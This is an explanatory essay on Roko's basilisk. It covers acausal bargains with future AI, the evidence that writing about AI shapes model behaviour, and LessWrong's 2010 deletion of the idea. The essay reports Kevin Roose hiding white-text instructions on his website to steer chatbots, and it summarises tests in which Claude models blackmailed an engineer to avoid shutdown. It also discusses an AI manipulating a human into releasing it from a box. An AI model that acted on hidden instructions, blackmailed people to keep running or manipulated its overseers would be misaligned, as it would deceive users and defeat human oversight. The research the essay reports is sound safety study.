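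An open agreement would avoid much of the guesswork of working out an unspoken offer from an AI that doesn't exist. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so people may need to make them early. For example, two groups that are equally likely to end up in control could each promise the other a tenth of whatever it wins. Both might want this as insurance now, but once one has won, it has nothing to gain by offering the deal. Each would still have to trust the other to keep its word.

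Rewards, like threats, can favor opposite actions. People in a humane future might reward those who slowed AI down until it was safe, while an AI with other goals might reward those who sped it up. You would again need to know which was more likely. But it is easier to guess what humane people would want than what an AI that doesn't exist yet would want, and if you guess wrong, you lose only what you gave up to help.

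Refusing to give in to threats can remove the reason for making them, but refusing an honest reward only loses you the reward. The difference is less clear if the AI controls everything. Someone whose share had shrunk almost to zero might have nothing to live on, and if only helpers could be sure of keeping enough to live on, the promised reward would work like a threat. To avoid this, Hubinger's fourth scheme would need to guarantee everyone a decent minimum.

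### Superrational cooperation

The hopeful version is based on the general theory of superrational cooperation, in which people cooperate because they expect others who reason as they do to reach the same conclusion. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term in 1983 and tried the idea on 20 friends and colleagues. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a simplified version of his game. Without consulting the others, each player either gives every other player $2 or takes $5. If everyone gives, each gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. Taking always pays $5 more if the others' choices are fixed. Giving is better for a selfish player only if it is evidence that each of the other 19 is at least 13 percentage points more likely to give (5/38 ≈ 0.13).

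In Hofstadter's experiment, 14 people defected and six cooperated. Some of the six had reasons other than superrationality, such as the result of a coin toss or a wish not to appear in print as a defector. Oesterheld also cites experiments on the prisoner's dilemma in which people defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know the other's choice. Superrational players would show this pattern, because once you know the other player's choice, your own is no longer useful evidence about it. But the usual explanation is that people were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that people reason superrationally in everyday life.

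His "donation ladder" is closer to the case of a superintelligence and the humans who came before it. Each person on a long list can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person down. People who don't know their place on the list should give, since the person above them probably reasons the same way. If they do know, the person at the top keeps the $2, because nobody above her could give her anything. The second person can foresee this and does the same, and so on down the list. People go on giving only if they stick to the policy they would have chosen before learning their places.

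A superintelligence deciding how to treat humans may be one of the most powerful beings that exist. If it suspects that something stronger exists elsewhere, it has some reason to treat weaker beings as it would want the stronger one to treat it. It loses that reason if it is sure that nothing stronger exists, unless it ignores this knowledge when deciding.

Even a generous superintelligence of this kind might not reward individuals for their past help. Oesterheld's cooperators promote one another's values, even when the partners they help can never help them in return. Each cooperator must care about the state of the world, including places where other cooperators live. The others must be able to work out what it values and have the power to promote it, and everyone must gain from the arrangement. Oesterheld mainly applies the theory to civilizations too far apart to interact, and thinks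 it rarely matters between people on Earth.

### What humans could offer

Soares thinks people are wrong to expect kindness from AIs that follow logical decision theories. He imagines a person deciding whether to release an AI that wants only paperclips. She can't fully understand its code, but sees a 50% chance that it would keep a promise to give humanity half the universe. On average, that gives humanity a quarter of the universe, so she releases it. She would also have released an AI that looked the same to her but would break the promise. The AI therefore gets out either way, and gets twice as many paperclips if it breaks its promise.

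Soares adds that a real superintelligence would probably manipulate her into releasing it without a deal. And if she understood AIs well enough to trust its promise, she could probably build one that was good to humans without getting anything in return. These are strong reasons not to expect rewards from an AI that is indifferent to people, but much weaker reasons to doubt gratitude from an AI or a society that already cares about people.

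Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, is more hopeful about what humans could offer. He suggests that people who survive elsewhere could simulate AIs that have taken over a world, and reward the ones that spare its inhabitants. In an example from his argument with Soares, a simulated AI that gives up one planet gets ten real ones, while a real AI that gives up a planet loses it. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be either gains 4.5 planets on average by giving one up. The bargain is worthwhile if the AI's chance of being simulated is more than one in 11.

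Soares replied that there are far too many possible AIs for the simulators to cover, so any particular AI should think it is almost certainly real. Matolcsi answered that the AI would be just as ignorant as the simulators about which AIs actually get built. They discussed a $100 bet on whose side a panel of judges would take. Even if Matolcsi is right, the AI has a reason only to spare humanity in general, not to favour the people who helped build it.

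### Where praise would count

Hubinger's fourth scheme would reward writing that did some good, so praising AI wouldn't be enough. An article that helped engineers notice a dangerous flaw could qualify even if it was rude about AI. Writers wouldn't need to advertise their help, since Habryka expects a superintelligent humanity to be very good at finding out who helped.

Compliments don't count as superrational cooperation either. Oesterheld argues that only someone who sincerely tries to help makes it more likely that others are doing the same. Someone who talks at length about cooperation and does little else has reason to expect the same from everyone who thinks the same way.

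Writing is most likely to be rewarded if the reward is being remembered. Alexander encourages people to join the debate, make art and publish predictions, and he expects even those who get everything wrong to be remembered. His examples include Yudkowsky, who warns about AI, and Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a prominent enthusiast for building it quickly. Historians who remember people on both sides would have no reason to prefer praise to criticism.

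Only an AI that enjoyed flattery would value praise for its own sake. Some people who are polite to chatbots as a precaution may have such an AI in mind. None of the arguments for rewarding past help gives a reason to expect one, and an AI that disliked flatterers is just as easy to imagine.

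## Separating out the ordinary effects of writing about AI

Writing about AI already changes how AI systems behave, through ordinary cause and effect. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and the models learn which names, claims and tones tend to occur together. Many chatbots can also search the web and base an answer on the pages they find. In both cases the text exists before the behaviour it influences, so the connection can be explained without an unusual decision theory.

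The two routes differ in how long their effects last. An article in a model's training data can affect the model's answers for as long as people use that model, even if the writer later deletes it. An article that a chatbot finds by searching can change the chatbot's answers within days, but the effect usually ends when the page changes.

### Kevin Roose and the hostile chatbots

Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, seems to have experienced both. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Nine days later, according to the timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024), Roose published "A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled". The chatbot, known as Sydney, had begged him to leave his wife. The article spread widely, and Futurism reports that the chatbot was far tamer afterwards.

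In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 2024), Kevin Roose reports that for months readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that sounded oddly hostile when his name came up. One user asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose "these days" and got a long rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." Llama 3 came out more than a year after Microsoft's Sydney and had no connection with Microsoft. An extract at Longreads includes Roose's report that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared his situation to a real-life Roko's basilisk.

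Roose thought that the systems had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot and therefore saw him as a threat. The association is plausible, but Llama 3's rant is poor evidence that it saw him as a threat. The model had probably learned from many accounts of a journalist whose article got a chatbot into trouble, and the user's question invited it to express a feeling. A model can write an angry speech for a chatbot without having a motive, just as it can write an angry letter for a character in a novel.

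The web developer Bjarnason likewise argues that the answer means only that "I hate that guy" is the most common response to Roose's name on the internet, not that a basilisk was judging him. This goes too far, because a model can combine a familiar character, such as the vengeful robot, with the name of someone for whom nobody has expressed hatred in print.

Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, had not exposed any chatbot, but he fared worse than Roose. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* mentions that Microsoft's Copilot accused him of crimes he had spent years reporting on. Presumably his name had appeared beside so many descriptions of crimes that the model attributed them to him. A false accusation like this can do more damage than a rant, and a model can produce one without any hostility toward the person.

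In 2024 Roose tried to repair his reputation. On the advice of experts, he used white text on his website to hide instructions from human visitors and ask AI models to portray him favourably. He also used strings of characters that mean nothing to people but can steer a model's answers. Within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the old coverage unless someone asked about it.

Roose admitted that the improvement might have been a coincidence. But his hidden text also included the false claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated the claim, while calling it humorous and untrue, so at least one chatbot had read the hidden text. The chatbots probably found it by searching, since the change came within days and companies take much longer than that to train a new model.

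The Roose case is good evidence that a writer's work can affect chatbots' answers about them. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots treat critics of AI worse than other people, because readers who got a bland answer about Roose had no reason to send him a screenshot. The chatbots also had no power to punish him beyond writing unpleasant things. A model's assessment of someone matters more when an employer uses it to choose between job applicants, and researchers have tested that situation directly.

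### Whether models mark down critics of AI

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the closest controlled test in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*. They took 566 real résumés that did not mention AI and had a model rewrite each applicant's introduction in four ways. The trusting version expressed confidence in AI, the sceptical version stressed the need for people to check AI's work, the neutral version described using AI as a practical tool, and the fourth did not mention AI. Seven models then compared pairs of résumés. The scores below are the percentage of comparisons that the trusting version won minus the percentage it lost.

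| Model | Trusting against neutral, same applicant | Trusting against sceptical, same applicant | Trusting against sceptical, different applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 81 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 55 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 56 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 42 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2 | 45 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 53 | 4 |

In the middle column, the sceptical résumé lost to an otherwise identical one about nine times in ten with GPT-4o. The penalty also applied to jobs such as chef and fitness instructor, where opinions about AI hardly matter. Résumés that never mentioned AI also beat the sceptical ones with all seven models.

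But real applicants compete with other people, not with copies of themselves, so for the last column the researchers compared two different applicants twice, swapping which of them was the sceptic. They counted a tie if the same person won both times. Most of the scores are close to zero, so the applicants' qualifications usually mattered far more than their attitude to AI.

The first column shows that Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred a neutral applicant to one who was enthusiastic about AI, and that two of the Claude and Gemini models barely distinguished between them. A writer who flatters AI therefore cannot count on a reward from today's models.

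The sceptical applicants were polite and constructive, so the test does not show how a model would treat someone who campaigned against AI. The models often explained their choices by calling the other applicant more "efficient" or "strategic". They may have learned this preference from business writing, in which case it reflects a fashion among employers rather than hostility to critics of AI, though it can still keep someone from getting a job. Telling GPT-4o to ignore opinions about AI did not reliably help. With that instruction, its preference for résumés that never mentioned AI over sceptical ones rose from 13 points to 82.

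Other experiments give reasons to doubt that models feel solidarity with AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 17 models for lists of the five best things to study, invest in or work on. Commercial models included AI in 88% of their lists, usually at or near the top. The researchers then examined how 12 models represent words internally. "Artificial intelligence" was closer than other academic fields to phrases such as "the leading academic discipline", but also to "the most disappointing academic discipline". This looks more like a result of AI's prominence in the training text than of the models' fondness for it.

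University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models generally judge the same text more favorably when it is attributed to a human than when it is attributed to another AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models side with AI against people.

Models can nevertheless favour people who praise them in particular. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to rate a job candidate who had complimented one chatbot and dismissed another. When GPT-4o's instructions identified it as ChatGPT, it gave the candidate an average score of 5.17 for preferring ChatGPT and 4.98 for preferring Gemini. When the instructions identified it as Gemini, the averages were 5.05 for preferring ChatGPT and 5.12 for preferring Gemini.

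The difference is small, and the design cannot separate a reward for the compliment from a penalty for the insult. The reversal is more informative. In word-association tests, models even favoured Kingo, a chatbot the researchers had invented, when their instructions said they were Kingo. Because one line of instructions can transfer this bias to an invented product, it is very unlike a lasting grudge against a person.

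*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a study of how models discuss their own makers, offers a better design for testing such biases. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 forms of request, such as asking whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. They publicly registered their method before running the main test.

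A simple average could be misleading. If one company's models were gentle about everybody and its scandals happened to be mild, its models would seem loyal even if they were not. Finke and Casper therefore allowed for how favourable each model was in general and how favourably all the models discussed each story. They measured what remained on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that a model always defended its maker and always condemned other companies.

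The measured bias was 0.15 for models from xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. There was no evidence of bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The newest models from the four companies with biased models showed the least bias, though they may also be better at noticing when they are being tested. The study cannot explain the bias, which developers might have trained in deliberately or by accident.

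Researchers could adapt this design to study critics by asking every company's models about people who have criticised each company. They could then check, for example, whether Anthropic's models describe Anthropic's critics more harshly than Google's models do. Critics of AI in general would be harder to study, because every language model is an AI and so none could serve as a neutral comparison.

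### How stories about AI affect its behaviour

Text can also affect how an AI treats everyone, regardless of who wrote it. If a model learns from novels and essays that AIs deceive people and resist being switched off, it may behave that way when it acts as an AI itself.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented articles, stories and plot summaries, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

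The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers had written the invented documents to match about two-thirds of the questions and kept the other questions separate. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

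| What the model had read | Questions that matched the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A coin toss would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is modest, and the stories of badly behaved AIs had no effect on the other questions. The benefit of the good examples is much clearer. On the LessWrong page about *Alignment Pretraining*, a commenter guessed that much of the effect occurred because the test questions closely resembled the documents. The results in the last column partly address that objection, although all the questions came from writing about AI safety and had the same format.

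The advantage lasted through the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away, but some of the harm lasted when they added such examples later in training. So frightening stories about AI do not always make models behave worse, and their effect may depend on when they appear in training.

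These models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and they only chose between two written options. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) covers work with much more capable models at Anthropic. In an earlier fictional test, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned to expect of AIs, most likely from science fiction.

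One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The team also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but it does not prove that science fiction caused the problem, because such stories might also correct a fault that came from somewhere else.

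A small set of conversations in which Claude helped people with their own ethical dilemmas was a more efficient remedy than fiction, and brought misbehaviour on the tests down to about zero. The team found that explaining why an action was right usually worked better than only showing a model the right action.

None of this gives an individual writer much influence. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of invented text, or roughly four million articles of 1,000 words. Adding about a tenth as much late in training gave most of the benefit, but that was still about 375,000 articles. One blog post is very unlikely to change how an AI treats humanity. It could more easily change what a chatbot says about the blogger, since a person's name may appear in only a few documents.

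### Writing for AI readers

Some people now write, or have models write, on the scale that would be needed. Aaron Silverbook's project Hyperstition AI is named after a word for an idea that helps make itself true. According to an announcement quoted by Lakin, the project has produced 5,000 novels and 40,000 short stories as training material, about 500 million tokens.

According to *Silicon Morality Plays*, a progress report on the project, the team had models summarise about 2,000 popular works of fiction and took another 3,000 plots from a public collection of summaries. It added three random storytelling devices to each plot for variety, then planned a billion tokens of stories about a kind of angel that loves humanity and keeps to Claude's constitution under pressure.

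The results were mixed. A later report, *Special Persona Training*, suggests that the stories may be too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well. Its author is now more pessimistic about using fiction to give an AI a good character, and worries that misleading a model during training about whether it is an angel could confuse it. One of the researchers who tested the angel stories thought they did less well than articles because novels contain less relevant information per page.

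Companies have a commercial reason to write for machines. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, uses the term "answer engine optimization" for hiding text on websites to influence AI systems. According to The Decoder, he compares trying to stop it to a game of cat and mouse. Roose's white text was an amateur version of the technique. Silverbook wants AIs to behave better towards everyone, while a company usually wants them to recommend its products, but both depend on an AI system reading what they write.

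### Politeness as a precaution

Many people say "please" to chatbots, and some joke that they want to be on the right side of the machines. Politeness alone is weak evidence of fear. *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports that its two authors noticed themselves typing "please" to ChatGPT, a word they had never said to a computer, and regarded it as a habit carried over from talking to people. Others may hope that politeness will get them a better answer. To measure politeness as a precaution, a survey would have to ask people for their reasons and separate the jokes from the real worries.

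In one experiment, rudeness did lead to harmful advice. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which helpful characters become harmful after someone insults them. One of the resulting assistants first gave a user careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. After a rude message, it recommended bypassing the breaker, which is a safety device.

The danger to that user was real, but it came from a habit the model had copied from fictional characters. Another set of stories featured helpers who start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something. The researchers chose both habits, so the experiment does not show that ordinary chatbots retaliate against rude users. It does give a sensible reason to keep stories about vengeful helpers from dominating a model's training, and perhaps a small reason to be civil to a model whose training you know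 nothing about.

If this kind of civility protects you at all, it protects you only from the model reading your message. A future AI might also read old conversations, but its response would depend on its own character, and these experiments give no evidence that it would record who was polite and reward them.

### A test for telling the two worries apart

To distinguish a causal worry from the basilisk argument, it is usually enough to ask whether the effect would still occur if nobody had ever tried to predict how an AI would treat people, and whether it would still occur if no AI ever read the text.

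| Worry | If nobody had predicted the AI's behaviour | If no AI came across the text |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is hostile about a journalist who criticised another chatbot | Still occurs | Disappears |
| A model marks down a job applicant for doubting AI | Still occurs | Disappears |
| Stories about hostile AIs make a model more hostile | Still occurs | Disappears |
| A superintelligence punishes people who knew of it and did not help | Disappears | Still occurs, if the AI can learn in some other way what they knew and did |

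Roose's article could have affected later chatbots even if nobody had wondered what they would say about him. The basilisk, by contrast, depends on people's predictions and would threaten even those who never wrote about it.

Suppose a future AI has learned from its training text to dislike critics of AI, and has enough power to harm them. By both questions this is a causal worry, even though the outcome resembles the basilisk. Developers can look for such a bias before they release a system, and can train against it. A worried writer might reasonably be careful about what they publish under their own name, as they would be if an employer might read it. But the worry gives them no reason to help build the AI, because the AI would be punishing people out of a learned dislike, not to get their help.

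## Deciding whether to discuss the idea: the 2010 deletion and its effects

Writing about the basilisk affects human readers as well as AI systems. The argument has badly frightened some readers, and people can lose sleep over it even if it is wrong. Anyone who runs a forum or writes about the subject therefore has to decide how to handle it. LessWrong's decision to delete the discussion in 2010 is probably the main reason people outside the forum have heard of the basilisk.

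### The deletion and the ban

Roko mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky quoted this remark in his reply, which the Alignment Forum reproduces. He wrote partly in capital letters and called Roko an idiot. He said he was removing the post to spare people the nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to do this would know enough detail, and wasn't sure he did himself. He thought people should leave any worthwhile deals with such AIs to a friendly AI.

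Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. *Don't Read This Post* (2016), by the anthropologist Beth Singler, reprints the notice he left. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if the argument was wrong, as he hoped it was. He told everyone to stop discussing "the banned topic".

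Roko deleted everything he had written on LessWrong and left. He returned briefly a few months later and supported keeping the idea quiet. According to the IFLScience article *Roko's basilisk*, he wrote that three smart people now thought it was a bad idea to spread it, though two of them had at first seen no harm in it. He said anyone who still wanted to know more deserved what they got.

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes how moderators enforced the ban by periodically deleting comments, leaving pages full of "comment deleted", while members wrote contorted posts that tried to discuss the subject without naming it. One angry member threatened to email right-wing bloggers every time he saw the moderators censor a post, hoping to get some harmful regulation passed that would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. This threat was ordinary blackmail, from a living person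 who could state his demand. The forum took it seriously, but Yudkowsky followed the advice he had given Roko and didn't give in.

The ban weakened slowly. About two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky discussed the basilisk in an uncensored Reddit thread. In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned it in a strip about an AI in a box, and LessWrong members discussed the strip in the thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. Yudkowsky told them that he was "feeling too lethargic to delete" the thread, but that they should discuss the basilisk elsewhere. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own page on the subject.

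### How the ban spread the idea

For those five years, LessWrong members who thought the argument was wrong could hardly explain why on their own forum, so other people told the story instead. In the 2014 thread, a commenter reported that a search for "lesswrong roko basilisk" returned RationalWiki's article first and nothing from Yudkowsky or LessWrong on the first page. Another commenter observed that banning a discussion removes good information and makes bad information easier to find.

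In July 2014, David Auerbach argued in Slate's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" that the basilisk threatened only people who had already committed to Yudkowsky's ideas about decisions, and that at least some LessWrong members had done so. Like later writers, he had only the forum's moderation as evidence, because the ban made better evidence hard to collect.

In the 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, about 73% of respondents knew what the basilisk was. Asked where they had read the argument, 20.2% named Roko's post and 19.6% named RationalWiki, while others had come across it on Reddit, in the news or by word of mouth. Roko's post had been on the forum for only a few hours, so many of the people who named it had probably read a copy. A hostile website had introduced about as many people to the argument as the original post had, even in the community the ban was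 meant to protect.

This is a clear example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it. It is weaker evidence that suppression usually fails, because, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, nobody hears about the censorship that works. The Alignment Forum calls the incident isolated and unusual, and warns against drawing strong conclusions without looking at other cases. Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, publicly shouted at a well-known member and then refused to explain himself. A moderator who quietly removed the post and wrote to Roko privately might have had more success.

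The idea still circulates, usually as a reason to build the AI. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko uses it to attack people in the AI industry who warn that AI could kill everyone but keep building it. He thinks they want the public to accept AI as inevitable, and he calls the basilisk an enticement to give up on human intention. That is a fair criticism of the popular version, but Roko wanted people to use their power to choose and build something else.

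### Yudkowsky's later explanation

On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he was shocked that Roko had immediately posted the idea on the public internet when Roko believed it would make future AIs torture anyone who thought of it. Yudkowsky said he himself had never thought the argument was right, but had feared that some unknown variant of it might work.

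He also thought that nobody could benefit from reading the post, so it didn't matter how likely the danger was. He compared the situation to David Langford's story "BLIT", in which the villains paint a deadly image on walls and the good characters try to remove it. He later regretted not making clear that his anger did not mean he agreed with Roko. RationalWiki quotes him calling the post's removal "a huge mistake".

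His 2010 comment mostly fits this account. In it, he hoped that the argument was false and doubted that anyone knew enough to put themselves in danger. But he also told readers that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive "to do extremely evil things". People who had read only that comment could reasonably conclude that he thought the danger was real.

His claim that the post could do no good is harder to accept. Roko was warning people against a particular design for a superintelligence, and if he was right, the people who hoped to build one needed to know. He could have told them privately, but that is an objection to where he published the warning. The public discussion was also useful, because it produced many of the objections that frightened readers later looked for.

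### Who took the argument seriously

The best-known evidence of harm is Roko's second-hand report of one anonymous person's nightmares. The claim grew as people repeated it. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes Slate as saying that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them to the point of breakdown. The plural may come from Yudkowsky's notice, which mentions harm to some readers but not a breakdown.

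Roko took the danger seriously, as his estimate of one in 500 and his later regret show. The readers who emailed RationalWiki were also distressed, although many of them already thought the idea was silly. Gwern, a prominent LessWrong contributor, reported that "only a few" members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who believed in it when they didn't know any believers. Another member guessed that fewer than ten people believed the argument, and that a larger number avoided it in case it was dangerous, because Yudkowsky had reacted so strongly. These are the impressions of people who may have wanted to defend the forum, but who were in a position to know its members.

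In the 2016 survey, 1,469 people said whether Roko's argument was correct. Of these, 5.1% said yes, 71.8% said no, and 23.1% said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. The 75 people who said yes probably include some who were joking or careless. Eight of them had said earlier that they didn't know what the basilisk was. Only about half of the 75 thought that arguments like this were dangerous because of decision theory, which is odd if the rest really expected the AI to punish them. But some believers may have skipped the question out of embarrassment.

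The survey also asked about the longest time people had ever spent worrying about the basilisk.

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
| Between a day and a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

More than half of these people had worried for at least a few seconds, yet most respondents to the same survey said they had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk. The number of people it has worried evidently depends on how the question is worded. Long-lasting worry was rare, but four of the 13 people in the last row had worried for years. Anxiety was more common among respondents with autism, and much more common among those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

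The answers also bear on a rumour that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the basilisk to raise money. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to the institute. But together they had given only $6,601, about 5% of all reported donations, which matches their share of the answers. People who had worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to donate, but their most common gift was $10. Someone who expected to be tortured for giving less than everything would be unlikely to give so little. The survey's organiser suspected that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to feel anxious about the basilisk. These figures don't show what the institute intended, but they give no sign that it made much money from the fear.

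### Ziz LaSota

The most widely reported case of serious fear is Ziz LaSota's. American authorities regard her as the leader of a group known as the Zizians. In 2025 The New York Times reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she described becoming convinced that if she went on trying to save the world, a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe.

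This is close to the reverse of what Roko described. His AI was friendly and punished people for doing too little to save the world. LaSota feared that hostile AIs would punish her for trying to save it, so complying with Roko's AI would only have put her in more danger.

Investigators have linked members of the group to six deaths in three American states, but prosecutors have not charged LaSota over any of them. *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026) relays The Baltimore Banner's report of a hearing on 12 November 2026. LaSota faces a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition after her arrest in Maryland in February 2025. She pleads not guilty and could go to prison for up to 15 years if convicted. At the hearing she asked to dismiss her court-appointed lawyer and represent herself, and the judge warned her that this would probably be a big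 mistake.

The blog is good evidence that LaSota was afraid, but it doesn't show that her fear led anyone to commit violence. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, which has close ties to LessWrong, described a broader danger to The New York Times. She thought the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone was already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. People can hold that belief without having heard of the basilisk.

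### Why the argument grips some readers

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *another lesswrongers are crazy article* points out that most of what the argument requires comes from the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on which the forum was founded. Each idea is strange to an outsider, but a regular reader in 2010 might already have believed that a superintelligence was coming, that a copy of your mind is you, that you should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and that a tiny chance of a vast harm deserves serious attention. Roko's conclusion would then have seemed only one step further. Regular readers also knew enough to find the objections, and most who commented rejected the argument.

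The argument also discourages people from checking it for mistakes. Roko thought the AI would be especially likely to punish people who had thought about it, and Yudkowsky told readers in capital letters not to think about such AIs in detail. Someone who accepted either warning could feel that looking for the flaw increased the danger, but if they stopped looking, they would still be afraid. Yudkowsky then deleted the comments, which were full of counterarguments, so people who were already frightened had fewer places to find an answer.

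Vivid stories can have a similar effect on people who don't believe them. One LessWrong member had always thought hell was absurdly unlikely. After reading the sermon on hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, he noticed that it felt more probable, though a novel was no evidence for it.

Singler explains the basilisk's appeal through the concept of implicit religion, in which commitments that people regard as secular take a religious form. Her article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines what the basilisk owes to older religious arguments, and the tension this creates in a community that is openly atheist and sees religion as opposed to reason. In Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, she finds it interesting that such a community is "adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". She also thinks utilitarianism's emphasis on numbers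 can hide the messier parts of human experience.

Besides Pascal's wager, the basilisk resembles a view about salvation that RationalWiki attributes to many Christian and Muslim theologians. They believe God will save people who never heard of the true religion, or give them a chance to accept it, while those who heard and rejected it go to hell. The basilisk likewise spares people who have never heard of it. On both views, telling people about the religion or the basilisk puts some of them in danger.

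Singler's reading helps explain why the story is easy to remember and why it troubles people who thought they had left such fears behind. In *Don't Read This Post*, she sets aside whether the argument is valid. Resembling a sermon about hell doesn't make the argument wrong, so objections to the basilisk need other grounds.

### Whether to delete, ignore or explain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual terms for dangerous information in *Information Hazards* (2011). He was mainly concerned with true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details. An attention hazard arises when pointing out an already available idea leads others to take it more seriously.

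If Roko had been right, his post would have been an idea hazard. Yudkowsky treated it as a possible idea hazard and created an attention hazard by banning it so conspicuously. Bostrom's remark that "In many cases, the best response is no response", quoted on the Alignment Forum, fits the case well.

Deletion makes most sense when the information is specific, few people have seen it and it has little legitimate use. It is also a normal way to deal with posts that upset a forum's members. Yudkowsky went further in 2014, when he wrote that experts should never discuss a serious information hazard in public, even to explain why the idea fails, because somebody might find a way to fix it. He was reluctant to publish his own objection to the basilisk for this reason.

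Two LessWrong members argued about this policy by comparing the idea to a computer program. One thought that secrecy leaves more mistakes undiscovered because fewer people examine the code. The other replied that public discussion is like running untested code on a system that must not fail. The second comparison is persuasive if reading the idea could do harm, but it doesn't justify keeping the objections from people who have already read the idea.

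A forum can also ignore the post. According to RationalWiki, LessWrong members often posted silly extensions of the forum's favourite ideas, which other members nearly always voted down and forgot. They might have forgotten Roko's post too. Ignoring it would not have helped the person with nightmares, though someone could have spoken to them privately. The forum can no longer let the idea be forgotten, because anyone who hears about the basilisk can find dozens of accounts of it in a few seconds.

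The remaining choice is to explain the argument together with the objections. A commenter in the xkcd thread suggested that LessWrong publish a short statement admitting that the deletion was an overreaction, defending the general practice of removing things that trigger people's anxiety, and pointing out that the thought experiment draws on serious research on decisions. Another LessWrong member thought knowing the argument could help someone guarding an AI locked in a box. The AI might one day make a similar threat, and a keeper who had never heard of one would be more likely to panic and release it.

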